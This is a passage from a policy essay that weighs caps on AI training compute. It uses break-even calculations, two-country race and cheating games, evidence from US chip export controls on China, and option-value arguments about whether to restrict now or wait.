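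| What a year's delay costs | Cost in points of risk | Break-even confidence if B is 20 | Break-even confidence if B is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing (all future people count, and AI is the only danger) | 0 | 98% | 88% |
| Exposure to other causes of extinction | 0.1 | 98% | 85% |
| The lives of people who die waiting | 0.75 | 94% | 66% |
| A year of 10 percent growth, lost for good | 1.7 | 90% | 38% |
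| Lives, and a life twice as good | 2.2 | 87% | 24% |

If the cap prevents a lot of risk, the choice of ethical view makes little difference. Even someone who counts only existing people should then support it unless they are at least 87 percent confident in long timelines. But the ethical view can determine whether someone should support the cap when it prevents only a little risk. People who expect AI to be fairly safe and to soon bring great benefits have good reason to oppose even a one-year delay.

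Longer delays make ethical views matter more. If a cap delayed TAI by ten years but made early worlds no safer than a one-year delay would, someone who counts only existing people's lives would put B at 12.5 and L at 7.9, and the break-even confidence would fall from 94 to 61 percent. With a starting B of 3, the cap would be a mistake on this view at any timeline. On the impersonal view with no other dangers, the ten-year delay would change almost nothing.

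Many people hold a view between these extremes. Someone who values humanity's future as much as the lives of everyone alive today would count extinction as twice as bad as the loss of those lives alone, which halves the relative weight of a year's deaths to about 0.38 points. With B at 3 and a one-year delay, the break-even confidence would then be 77 percent instead of 66.

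## What if the limit binds only some developers, or algorithms outgrow it?

A compute limit delays AI only while developers obey it and can't make up for it with better algorithms. Noncompliance and better algorithms both shrink B, the gain from restricting if TAI comes early, because they leave researchers less extra time. They can also shrink L, because people in a late world then wait less for the benefits of AI. If every gain and loss were proportional to the delay, halving the delay would halve both B and L, and the break-even confidence wouldn't change.

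But some losses don't shrink when the limit leaks. Suppose a watertight limit would gain 22 points in an early world and lose 3 in a late one, and that inspections and spent political support subtract another 2 points in both. B is then 20, L is 5 and the break-even confidence is 80 percent. If leaks halve the delay, B falls to 9 and L to 3.5, which lowers the break-even confidence to 72 percent. Leaks do much more damage if they help a less careful developer catch up, since B can then become negative.

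### How fast do algorithms erode a cap?

A cap on training compute limits the number of operations used in training, so capabilities can still rise as algorithms improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. If the factor were slightly higher, at 3.5, a fixed cap would permit ten times as much effective compute after about 1.8 years and a hundred times as much after about 3.7.

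In the earlier example of an early world, TAI required 100 times the compute of today's largest run and algorithms did not improve, so a permanent freeze would have prevented TAI. If algorithms instead improve 3.5-fold a year, TAI arrives after 1.7 years without a freeze and 3.7 years with one, so even a permanent freeze delays TAI by only two years.

That assumes algorithms improve as fast under the limit as without it, which is unlikely if the limit also covers experiments. In Whitfill and colleagues' formula, once compute for experiments stops growing, A^β (algorithm quality raised to the power β) rises linearly instead of exponentially. If β is 1, a tenfold improvement would then take 7.2 years instead of 1.8. If β is 0.5, it would take about three and a half years.

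A cap on individual training runs wouldn't slow algorithmic progress in this way, because companies could use the chips they saved for more experiments. Under Gan's rule that research speed grows with the square root of compute, a company that doubled its compute for experiments would improve its algorithms tenfold in 1.3 years, while the cap stayed fixed. If regulators cut capabilities research from 50 percent of a company's compute to 5 percent, research would slow to about a third of its previous speed, and the same improvement would take 5.8 years. Rules that limit all research compute should therefore stay effective longer than rules that limit only the largest runs, although nobody has measured the square-root relationship reliably.

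### Lowering the cap and restricting research

Regulators could respond by lowering the cap as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, they would have to halve the cap about every six and a half months to hold effective compute constant. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would fall to 2.3 × 10²⁵ after three years.

Lower caps are harder to enforce because smaller groups of chips can break them. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). Their draft agreement would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, inspectors would need to monitor single chips within three years to get the same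 assurance. Ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous too, and Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could or should monitor them.

The draft sets its caps very low to leave a margin. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve runs above 10²². It limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a 10²⁴-FLOP run would match one of today's 10²⁷-FLOP runs after 6.3 years. MIRI's team thinks the halt may have to last for decades, so even this margin isn't enough.

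Sudden advances are another problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute requirements 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. The draft would let the head of a technical body lower the caps immediately in an emergency, which helps only if officials hear about the discovery in time. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

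The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in some organisations and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to track many of them.

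They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and support it only because they see no other way to prevent superintelligence. They admit that a few people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers would be hard to catch. Their draft agreement would also mean giving up beneficial AI and the American lead, and governments could misuse its surveillance powers. They describe their numerical limits as guesses and acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist.

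One of their assumptions is already out of date. The draft concentrates on training because, in 2025, they judged that existing models weren't capable enough for running them to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They warned that once AI could do a substantial part of AI research, governments would also have to control inference, which is harder to monitor. METR's estimate that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests that AI can now do that much of the research.

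### How long can one country hold back?

A limit in one country also leaves its rivals free to continue. *Agreements Have a Clock* adds to Gan's takeoff model a second country that is six months behind the first. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion, adopting methods the leader has already worked out. Diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap G each month, so the follower's total speed is a + δG.

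If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy and slows down as it approaches. Let u be δG / a at the moment of the halt, the ratio of copying to original research. If original research continues at a steady speed,

time to catch up ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

When copying accounts for four-fifths of the follower's progress, u is 4 and the ratio is about 2. A six-month lead then gives the leader 12 months before the follower catches up, compared with six if the follower copied nothing. Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project and calculated the importance of copying from it, so the model isn't independent evidence for either figure. Scher and colleagues expect the nearest Chinese company to catch up only about six months into an American pause.

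### Which limits backfire when a rival races?

The next table shows the risk of global catastrophe in the two-country model when the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. The break-even figures also depend on the assumption that each policy does as much harm in a late world as a five-point increase in risk.

| Policy | Risk if danger ends when the first country finishes | Break-even confidence | Risk if danger continues until both finish | Break-even confidence |
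|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | – | 99% | – |
| Leader caps its monthly risk | 97% | Always a mistake | 99% | Always a mistake |
| Leader uses only older models for research | 87% | Always a mistake | 97% | 29% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months, all compute to customers | 71% | 64% | 96% | 38% |
| Leader limits research to 5% and gives safety 25% | 41% | 89% | 86% | 72% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months, with more safety research | 29% | 91% | 94% | 50% |
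| Both pause for 24 months, with safety research | 6.7% | 94% | 79% | 80% |

Two domestic rules backfire when the leading country has a rival. Without one, the cap on monthly risk lowers the leader's chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and the rule about older models lowers it to 68 percent. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end of takeoff, when models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous level with less safety knowledge. Under the risk cap, the follower's contribution to global risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points.

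Fixed compute shares do better because they spread the delay over the whole of takeoff. With a rival close behind, it may be safer to gain time while AI is still weak, although one of the AI Futures Project's criticisms of its own proposal is that shares gain too much of their time in that period.

The two risk columns differ in what they assume about how the race ends. The first makes the large assumption that the leader's success also removes the danger from the follower, perhaps because the leader uses its AI to defend the world. The second assumes that the follower still goes through its own takeoff, in which case the leader's best pause lowers the risk by only five points. Anyone who doubts that the winner could or would protect everyone should therefore value restraint by one country much less.

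### Why an agreement weakens with time

A joint pause lowers the risk most because neither country falls behind, but each could still gain by cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* illustrates this with a game in which each government gets 2.5 units if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond in time. If the rival does respond in time, both race.

With a chance c of getting caught, cheating is worth 1.0 × c + 3.2 × (1 − c). This equals 2.5 when c is 32 percent, so inspectors don't need to be nearly certain of catching a cheating country, but they do need to catch it before it overtakes the other one. At the start of the pause they have 12 months, and an inspection system that takes 31 months on average to discover cheating is good enough.

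Growing compute shortens that time. After a year the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and inspections would have to be about 40 percent more intensive. Each government gains 1.5 units from cooperating instead of racing, so it won't pay more than that for inspections. That amount no longer covers the inspections needed once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, which gives the example's 18.9-month limit.

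The agreement could last until month 25.5 if the countries also promised to match each other's safety research and could verify it. Cooperation would then be safer and worth more to both, so they would be willing to pay for closer inspection. An agreement would be harder to sustain between more similar rivals. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would work at the assumed cost of monitoring.

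These dates show how the parts of the problem interact, but they aren't forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs and states that there is no evidence for how much each country values survival or control. The game also uses lower risks than the takeoff model, with a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. At the takeoff model's 80 percent, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than restart such a dangerous race. Its threat to respond wouldn't be believable until safety research had made racing less deadly, and cooperation would work only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

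### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Gan's game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Carlsmith argues that AI development may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same, but would race otherwise.

In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to race has good reason to race too, since winning is safer than losing and better for that country. But if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points.

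Whether the prize is worth that risk depends on how much the government dislikes sharing power. If extinction is worth 0 and a future the government leads is worth 1, then racing against a rival that holds back is worth 0.5, and joint restraint is worth 0.9 times the value of a shared future. Restraint is therefore better if a shared future is worth more than 0.56. If a shared future is halfway in value between leading and following, restraint is better as long as the government values a world led by its rival at more than about a ninth of a world it leads itself. A government below that threshold sees its rival's victory as nearly as bad as extinction, and it is in a prisoner's dilemma after all.

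The same is true of the game in *Agreements Have a Clock*. It assumes a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if only one country races. With the other inputs unchanged, cheating is worse for a country than cooperating once that chance is above 34 percent. Neither government would then need the threat of discovery to keep its promise, and inspections would reassure each that the other was holding back.

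Carlsmith doesn't conclude that countries will slow down without enforcement, because leaders may hold false beliefs about the danger. A leader who thinks the risk of losing control is imaginary will race regardless and won't want an agreement. But if the race is a stag hunt, assuming the other side will cheat can be self-fulfilling. So B depends partly on what governments believe about each other. The same American limit might gain a great deal if China followed, but little if China saw it as a chance to overtake.

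### Would a cap cost the leaders their advantage?

Some people who worry about AI risk oppose caps because caps would let other developers catch up. More companies would then be at the frontier, making them harder to coordinate and making it more likely that one would be reckless. Gloor accepts that this is a drawback but thinks letting today's leaders press ahead unprepared is no better.

He also thinks people exaggerate how easily newcomers would catch up. Large training runs would stay expensive even as compute got cheaper. The leaders could keep models they had trained before the cap with more compute than anyone else would be allowed to use for years. Regulators could move the cap over time and let companies with good safety records train larger models.

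His point about expense depends on what newcomers are trying to match. Suppose a run at the cap costs $500 million and a dollar buys 40 percent more compute each year. After three years the run still costs $182 million, which few companies can afford. But if algorithms also improve 3.5-fold a year and the improvements spread, matching the capabilities of today's $500 million model will cost about $4 million by then. A cap can therefore keep the leaders ahead while many more developers become able to build models at any given level of danger.

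The two-country model partly supports Gloor. The leader stays ahead if it keeps 0.86 percent of its compute on capabilities research, because a follower that catches up has nobody left to copy. However, such a slow leader would have almost no time to respond if its rival sped up. With a 5 percent share, the leader could halt at any time and the follower would still need at least 4.5 months to catch up. These figures assume that the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's speed, and a stronger rival would reduce the leader's margin.

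### What chip controls on China show

American controls on chip exports are the closest thing to a real test of compute limits. Since October 2022, the United States has tightened them in stages to keep Chinese companies from getting the compute needed for frontier AI. For much of that time, these companies could still rent controlled chips in other countries.

A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to close this gap by stopping companies from using remote access to get round the limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total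 processing performance", or roughly 760 H100 chips. At half their maximum speed, that many chips could do a 10²⁴-FLOP training run in a month, but a 10²⁷-FLOP run would take them about 85 years.

Data centres that linked their chips together would have to count them as one site, which limits how far they could avoid the rule by splitting chips between sites. The rule also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. But data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so most of the effect is still to come.

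Measures of how far the earlier controls held China back vary widely. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the performance gap was 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. In December, 祁's *美国大模型为何再度领先* (2026), a Chinese commentary on why American models had pulled ahead again, cited scores on Artificial Analysis's index of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one, a gap of 28 percent.

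China's apparent fall over two months was partly due to a harder test. At the end of October, Artificial Analysis added real software engineering, scientific tasks and more private questions to its test. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, ranked fourth on the old version and twelfth on the new one. 祁 thinks the new test may have exposed weaknesses that older ones missed. Easy tests make strong models look alike, so the small gaps earlier in the year are poor evidence that compute hardly matters.

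Delays to new models are more direct evidence. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.AI, a competitor, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that the new restrictions could delay the launch until early 2027 or later. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. These are expectations, and a longer gap between releases doesn't always mean slower progress, since each release might be a bigger improvement.

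The effect of chips is also hard to separate from the effect of copying. Chinese companies have used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the American government and American AI companies clamping down on the companies' usual methods at the same time. If Chinese progress now slows, chip controls won't be the only cause.

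Judging by the two-country model, the crackdown on copying could matter more than chip controls. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as chip controls might, raises the time it needs to catch a halted leader from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the rate at which it copies raises that time to 14.9 months. The leader can then pause for longer, which lowers the global risk from 29 percent to 24 percent when the follower's research is slowed and to 18 percent when its copying is.

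Four years of export controls therefore show that a developer with less compute can stay fairly close to a leader it can learn from, but not how fast the leader would advance if its own compute were limited. A limit on every frontier developer would leave no unrestricted leader to learn from, so it would probably slow progress more than export controls have slowed it in China.

### Do leaks matter more in early or late worlds?

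Leaks to rivals do the most damage in early worlds, where an unrestricted developer could reach dangerous AI during the extra time. Gloor argues that leaks matter little if TAI is more than a decade away, because developers who evade the limit still can't build anything that threatens humanity's survival. Leaks therefore reduce B more than L, which makes a restriction harder to justify.

Suppose B is 20 and L is 5 if everyone obeys the limit. A rival that ignores it might cut B to 8. In a late world, the rival does no catastrophic harm, and people can buy its AI products while domestic companies hold back, so L might fall to 4. The break-even confidence then drops from 80 to 67 percent.

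Gloor's argument is weaker if the leak has lasting effects. A less careful country that overtook the leader during a long limit might still be ahead when TAI became possible. If this raised L to 8, the break-even confidence would be 50 percent. In the two-country model, the other country overtakes the leader only if the leader stops nearly all its capabilities research, so this danger is greater under a long one-sided pause than under a limit that lets a small share of that research continue.

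Algorithmic progress has the opposite pattern, because its effect builds up over time. It would only partly weaken a one-year cap, but at 3.5-fold yearly progress, a fixed cap would permit about 275,000 times as much effective compute after ten years. A longer cap would also give other countries more time to catch up. Scher and colleagues expect that an agreement between only the United States and China would probably hold for a couple of years before another country's developers reached the frontier. That might be long enough to cover a takeoff that began soon, but a limit meant to last into the late 2030s would need participation from nearly every country and some way to restrain algorithmic progress.

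## Is restricting too early easier to correct than restricting too late?

A government that doesn't know when TAI would arrive could impose a compute limit years before it does much good, or wait until AI is too powerful for a limit to help. Gloor thinks waiting too long is much worse. He calls slowing too late "irrecoverably bad" but says slowing too early "might still be fine". If he is right, an unsure government should lean towards acting early.

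His reason, that leaks matter little if TAI is far off, supports only part of the claim. The government might still be unable to lift the limit, or the limit might do lasting damage. And waiting another year is disastrous only if takeoff comes so soon that a limit imposed after that year would achieve little.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have studied decisions in which one mistake is permanent and the other isn't since at least the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody knows how much people will value it later. Suppose building on a valley is worth 10 units, and preserving it is equally likely to turn out to be worth 0 or 18. Preservation is worth 9 on average, so building looks slightly better.

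Now suppose people will know the valley's value in a year. Waiting lets them build if it is worth nothing and preserve it if it is worth 18, which gives them 14 on average. Even if waiting loses them 1 unit, they end up with 13, compared with 10 from building immediately. Building now would give up this advantage, because nobody can turn a housing estate back into wilderness. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. Economists call the advantage "option value" or "quasi-option value", and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

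Failing to act can also be the irreversible mistake. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) gives the example of a polluted lake, which may lose its trout for good if another species takes their place. A government that controls the pollution and then learns that the lake was never in danger can let the pollution resume, but if it does nothing and the trout disappear, later controls won't bring them back. Gloor's argument for an early compute limit has the same structure.

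Fisher and Hanemann define the option value of acting as the value of future information if the government acts now, minus the value of that information if it doesn't. The option value is positive only if acting leaves more room to respond to what people learn than not acting does. If a compute limit were as hard to remove as the trout are to restore, its option value could be zero or negative.

### Restrict now or wait a year?

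Suppose, as an illustration, that everyone will learn in a year whether TAI is coming early or late. A government that restricts now gains B in an early world. In a late world it loses c, the cost of an unnecessary year-long limit, and then lifts the limit. A government that waits restricts only if it learns that it is in an early world, and by then it can gain only a fraction f of B. With p as the probability of an early world,

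value of restricting now = pB − (1 − p)c

value of waiting = p × f × B

Restricting now is therefore better when

p(1 − f)B > (1 − p)c

Let p be 20 percent, B be 10 and c be 1. If waiting preserves half of the gain, the left side is 1.0 and the right side is 0.8, so the government should restrict now. If waiting preserves 70 percent of the gain, the left side falls to 0.6 and the government should wait. The two choices are equally good when waiting preserves 60 percent of the gain.

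The chance to lift the limit later makes restricting more attractive. With a permanent loss of 5 units, the break-even confidence was 67 percent in the one-period formula, but it rises to 83 percent if f is 0.5 and 75 percent if f is 0.7. The chance to restrict later also makes waiting more attractive, so option value doesn't automatically favour either choice.

Gan's takeoff model gives a rough idea of f. If takeoff began today, a one-month pause would be worth about 75 percent as much in 12 months as it would be now, and 33 percent as much in 15 months. In 17 months it would do harm. If takeoff is several years away, waiting a year loses very little. Waiting would still be slightly favoured if it lost all of the gain in a quarter of early worlds and a tenth of it in the rest, because the average f would be 0.675.

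### What if the evidence is late or unclear?

The evidence might take longer than a year to arrive. The next table uses the same numbers, with f at 0.5 for the first year. Each further year of waiting halves the remaining gain in an early world, while restricting for another year loses one more unit in a late world.

| Years until the truth is known | Value of restricting now | Value of waiting |
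|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 0.25 |

Late evidence favours waiting here because the loss in the early world never exceeds B, while the cost of an unnecessary limit keeps growing. It would favour restricting if most of that cost were a single expense, such as setting up inspections. If c stays at 1 however long the limit lasts, restricting is worth 1.2 after two years and waiting is worth 0.5.

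The evidence could also be ambiguous. Suppose that after a year a warning sign appears in 80 percent of early worlds and 20 percent of late ones, and that the government restricts from then on only if it sees the sign. In the fifth of early worlds without the sign, a government that had restricted at once would lift the limit by mistake. If that forfeits the whole gain, the advantage of restricting at once drops from 1.0 to 0.8, and the two choices become equally good. False alarms in late worlds don't affect the comparison, because the government would respond to them in either case. But because of them, an early world is only 50 percent likely even after the sign appears.

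Real evidence will probably be at least this unclear. METR's estimate that AI is accelerating Anthropic's research was the kind of warning people had been waiting for, but outsiders can't see most of the evidence, and some researchers have other explanations for the acceleration. Better knowledge of timelines wouldn't remove all the uncertainty. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that regulators must also write their rules before they know how productive safety research is.

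### Do people learn more by waiting or by using AI?

So far, this section has assumed that the evidence arrives regardless of what the government does. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) make a similar assumption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, AI may turn out to have very harmful uses, and some industries that have adopted it by then will be unable to switch back. People learn about this danger as time passes, however little they use AI, and each year without a disaster makes them more confident that none is coming.

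In the paper's numerical example, the probability that AI is dangerous starts at 20 percent, and a dangerous AI takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. The probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 percent after 40. The best policy is to start with the industries where AI could do least harm and reach full use after about 40 years. If AI raises economic growth to 3.8 percent a year instead of 2.6, full use should take almost 60 years, because more capable AI would also do more damage and a short delay matters less when the future benefits are so large. The longer delay is best only if the possible damage is greater than what AI produces; otherwise, faster growth is a reason to adopt AI sooner.

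These dates are a poor guide to how long a compute limit should last. In the example, AI starts out no better than existing technology and then pulls ahead by only 0.6 or 1.8 percent a year, so people lose little by waiting. In the slower case, the model's equations imply that no industry should adopt AI for about the first 18 years. Years without a disaster are also weaker evidence about a takeover, since today's AI systems may be harmless only because they are too weak to take control. Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution in interpreting their results, and note that early use could help people learn about misuse or could add to the risk.

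Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls their assumption "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by use. His model has two periods, and if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it. Suppose full use brings 1 unit of benefit per period, along with 4 units of damage if AI is harmful, and that people value the second period 90 percent as much as the first. Without learning, they should use AI only if the chance that it is harmful is below 25 percent. If they can learn and then stop, full use is worthwhile up to a 39 percent chance. At 35 percent, they expect to lose 0.4 units in the first period but gain 0.585 in the second, because they will continue only if AI is harmless.

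Adopting AI quickly is much less attractive if people can't stop. With the same numbers, the justified level of adoption in the first period would be about 69 percent of full scale at a 20 percent chance of harm, and zero at a 35 percent chance.

Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can notice and respond to. His argument doesn't apply well to a loss of control, because there might be no clear sign of that danger before the catastrophe. Many compute limits would also let people keep learning from using AI. If a rule restricts only capabilities research, companies can still sell their existing models and people can still find out what those models do, though they would wait longer to learn about stronger ones.

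*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by use with learning by waiting. In its model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology and can't reverse the decision. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, because it either captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm wants or has learned.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an "adaptive speed limit" gives the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator caps how far the technology may scale in each period, at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and revises its plans for later caps as evidence comes in. A firm may go slower than the cap, for instance because it has private information about a danger. Since the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, society also gains from that caution. The regulator never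 has a reason to abandon this rule later, so it doesn't need to commit to it in advance. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), shows that a cap on research that varies with the regulator's beliefs gives a similar guarantee when the regulator doesn't know what else the firm might learn.

An adaptive limit makes both timing mistakes smaller because the government commits to only one step at a time. But the proof assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale, can enforce the cap, and wants what is best for society. The proof also doesn't determine how high the cap should be. If the danger is small, a cap might rarely slow anyone down.

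Koh and Sanguanmoo themselves think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 now looks premature. They argue that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and that building them has taught people a great deal. That is some evidence against restricting early. But a pause could still have been a reasonable precaution, because nobody in 2023 could be sure that the next few models would be safe.

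### Could an early limit become permanent?

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Some of these harms would mostly end with the pause, such as paperwork that crowds out real safety work. Others could last much longer. Developers might move their work underground or to less cooperative countries. If the rules exempted national security, research could shift to the military, which would be less open to democratic oversight and might emphasize destructive uses more. A strong enforcement apparatus could push society towards totalitarianism.

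A short pause could also turn into a permanent ban without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the date for launching superintelligence arrives, officials might decide to wait a little longer. Even if every official is consistent, each new group of officials might be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo's result doesn't rule this out, because the regulator in their model has the same preferences throughout.

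Some of the damage could happen even if no government adopts a limit. If campaigners demand a pause but governments refuse, and no catastrophe follows, people may ignore the campaigners' next warning. AI companies might also join forces to play down the risks and push safety researchers aside. Bostrom acknowledges that a failed campaign could also do good, for instance by attracting money for safety research.

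Opponents can't give full weight to all these dangers, because a limit can't both last forever and end abruptly. AI Impacts expects governments to find rules easier to pass than to remove. If that is right, a permanent ban is more likely, but a sudden repeal that would release an overhang is less likely.

In the two-period example, suppose the government might fail to lift the limit after learning that TAI is far off. If it fails, the loss in a late world is 5 units instead of 1. The table gives the highest chance of failure at which restricting now is still at least as good as waiting.

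| Probability of an early world | Waiting preserves 70% of the gain | Waiting preserves 50% | Waiting preserves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Wait in any case | 6% | 38% |
| 30% | 7% | 29% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | Restrict in any case |

If someone thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that advanced AI will arrive early, a small chance that a limit on compute would become permanent can be enough to justify waiting to impose it, but the risk of permanence matters much less to someone who puts the chance of early arrival at 50 percent.

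The chance that a pause becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. If a leading company slows down alone, its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, especially if it came from a popular movement against AI rather than from technical advice. Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced international ban would be the most likely to become permanent, since development couldn't continue anywhere. So the limits that work best against rivals are also the hardest to undo. A fixed expiry date would help, but caps that have one are the most likely to cause a surge.

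### Bets that pay off only if timelines are short

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried about political backlash well before the current debate. In *Import AI 405*, Clark (2025) separated "no regret" actions, which help whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2040, from "regretful actions", which people would regret if timelines turned out to be long. His no-regret actions included independent testing organisations, better monitoring of AI's economic effects, stronger security at AI companies, and investment in chip factories and electricity.

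His examples of regrettable actions included extreme security measures and mandatory third-party testing before release. Companies that found extreme security burdensome might later abandon it, and he saw the fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, as a preview of the reaction to mandatory testing. Loud warnings about specific misuses could also make people less receptive to later warnings if those misuses never happened.

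Not everyone would accept his classification. Supporters of a compute limit might well regret investment in chip factories, because it adds to the compute they want to restrain. Views about what is premature can also change quickly. Twenty months after Clark called compulsory testing a potentially regrettable bet, Amodei, who runs the same company, was asking for laws on testing and auditing.

### Building the brakes before using them

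Governments could prepare a limit now and decide later whether to impose it. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes", and the employees who signed the July 2026 open letter asked the US government to support an international version of it. *Radical Optionality* argues that uncertainty about transformative AI gives both optimists and pessimists reason to build governments' regulatory capacity now. To prepare, governments could learn to count chips and inspect data centres, agree on definitions of capabilities research, and decide which evidence would trigger a limit.

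Preparation raises f, the share of the gain that remains after a wait. Suppose f is 0.7 for a government that is ready to act and 0.35 for an unprepared one, which has only an even chance of getting a rule in place in time. If p is 20 percent and B is 10, waiting is worth 0.7 units without preparation and 1.4 with it, before subtracting the cost of preparing. Restricting now is worth 1.2. Preparing and then waiting is therefore the best choice if preparation costs less than 0.2 units. It is better than waiting unprepared if preparation costs less than 0.7.

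Gloor accepts part of this argument. He wants limits almost as soon as possible, but thinks a short wait might be worthwhile if a sloppy rule would block later improvements. If a sloppy rule today would gain 6 units in an early world and a better one next year would gain 7, waiting would be better in both early and late worlds.

Preparing to restrict compute also leaves governments free not to do it. Carlsmith supports a serious effort to make restraint possible, but worries that international limits could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage. He thinks these harms could sometimes outweigh the benefits, even if a significant risk from misaligned AI remained. Preparation carries risks too, since a system for inspecting every large data centre could become the first part of the control apparatus that Bostrom fears.

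The main objection is that the means of restricting compute may not be ready in time. Clark wrote that his no-regret actions would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027, and the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Inspections and international agreements could easily take longer than that to set up. A government that took this forecast seriously would have to start with whatever crude limit it could already enforce and improve it later.

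Even a government that has finished preparing might wait too long for proof. Gloor asks people who oppose acting now which signs they are waiting for. A government could answer him by choosing the signs in advance, but they would have to appear before the point of no return, and nobody knows when that is. In the two-period example, with f at 0.5, restricting becomes the better choice once the probability of an early world passes 17 percent. A government that followed this rule would often impose limits that turned out to be unnecessary, and it would need voters willing to tolerate several false alarms.
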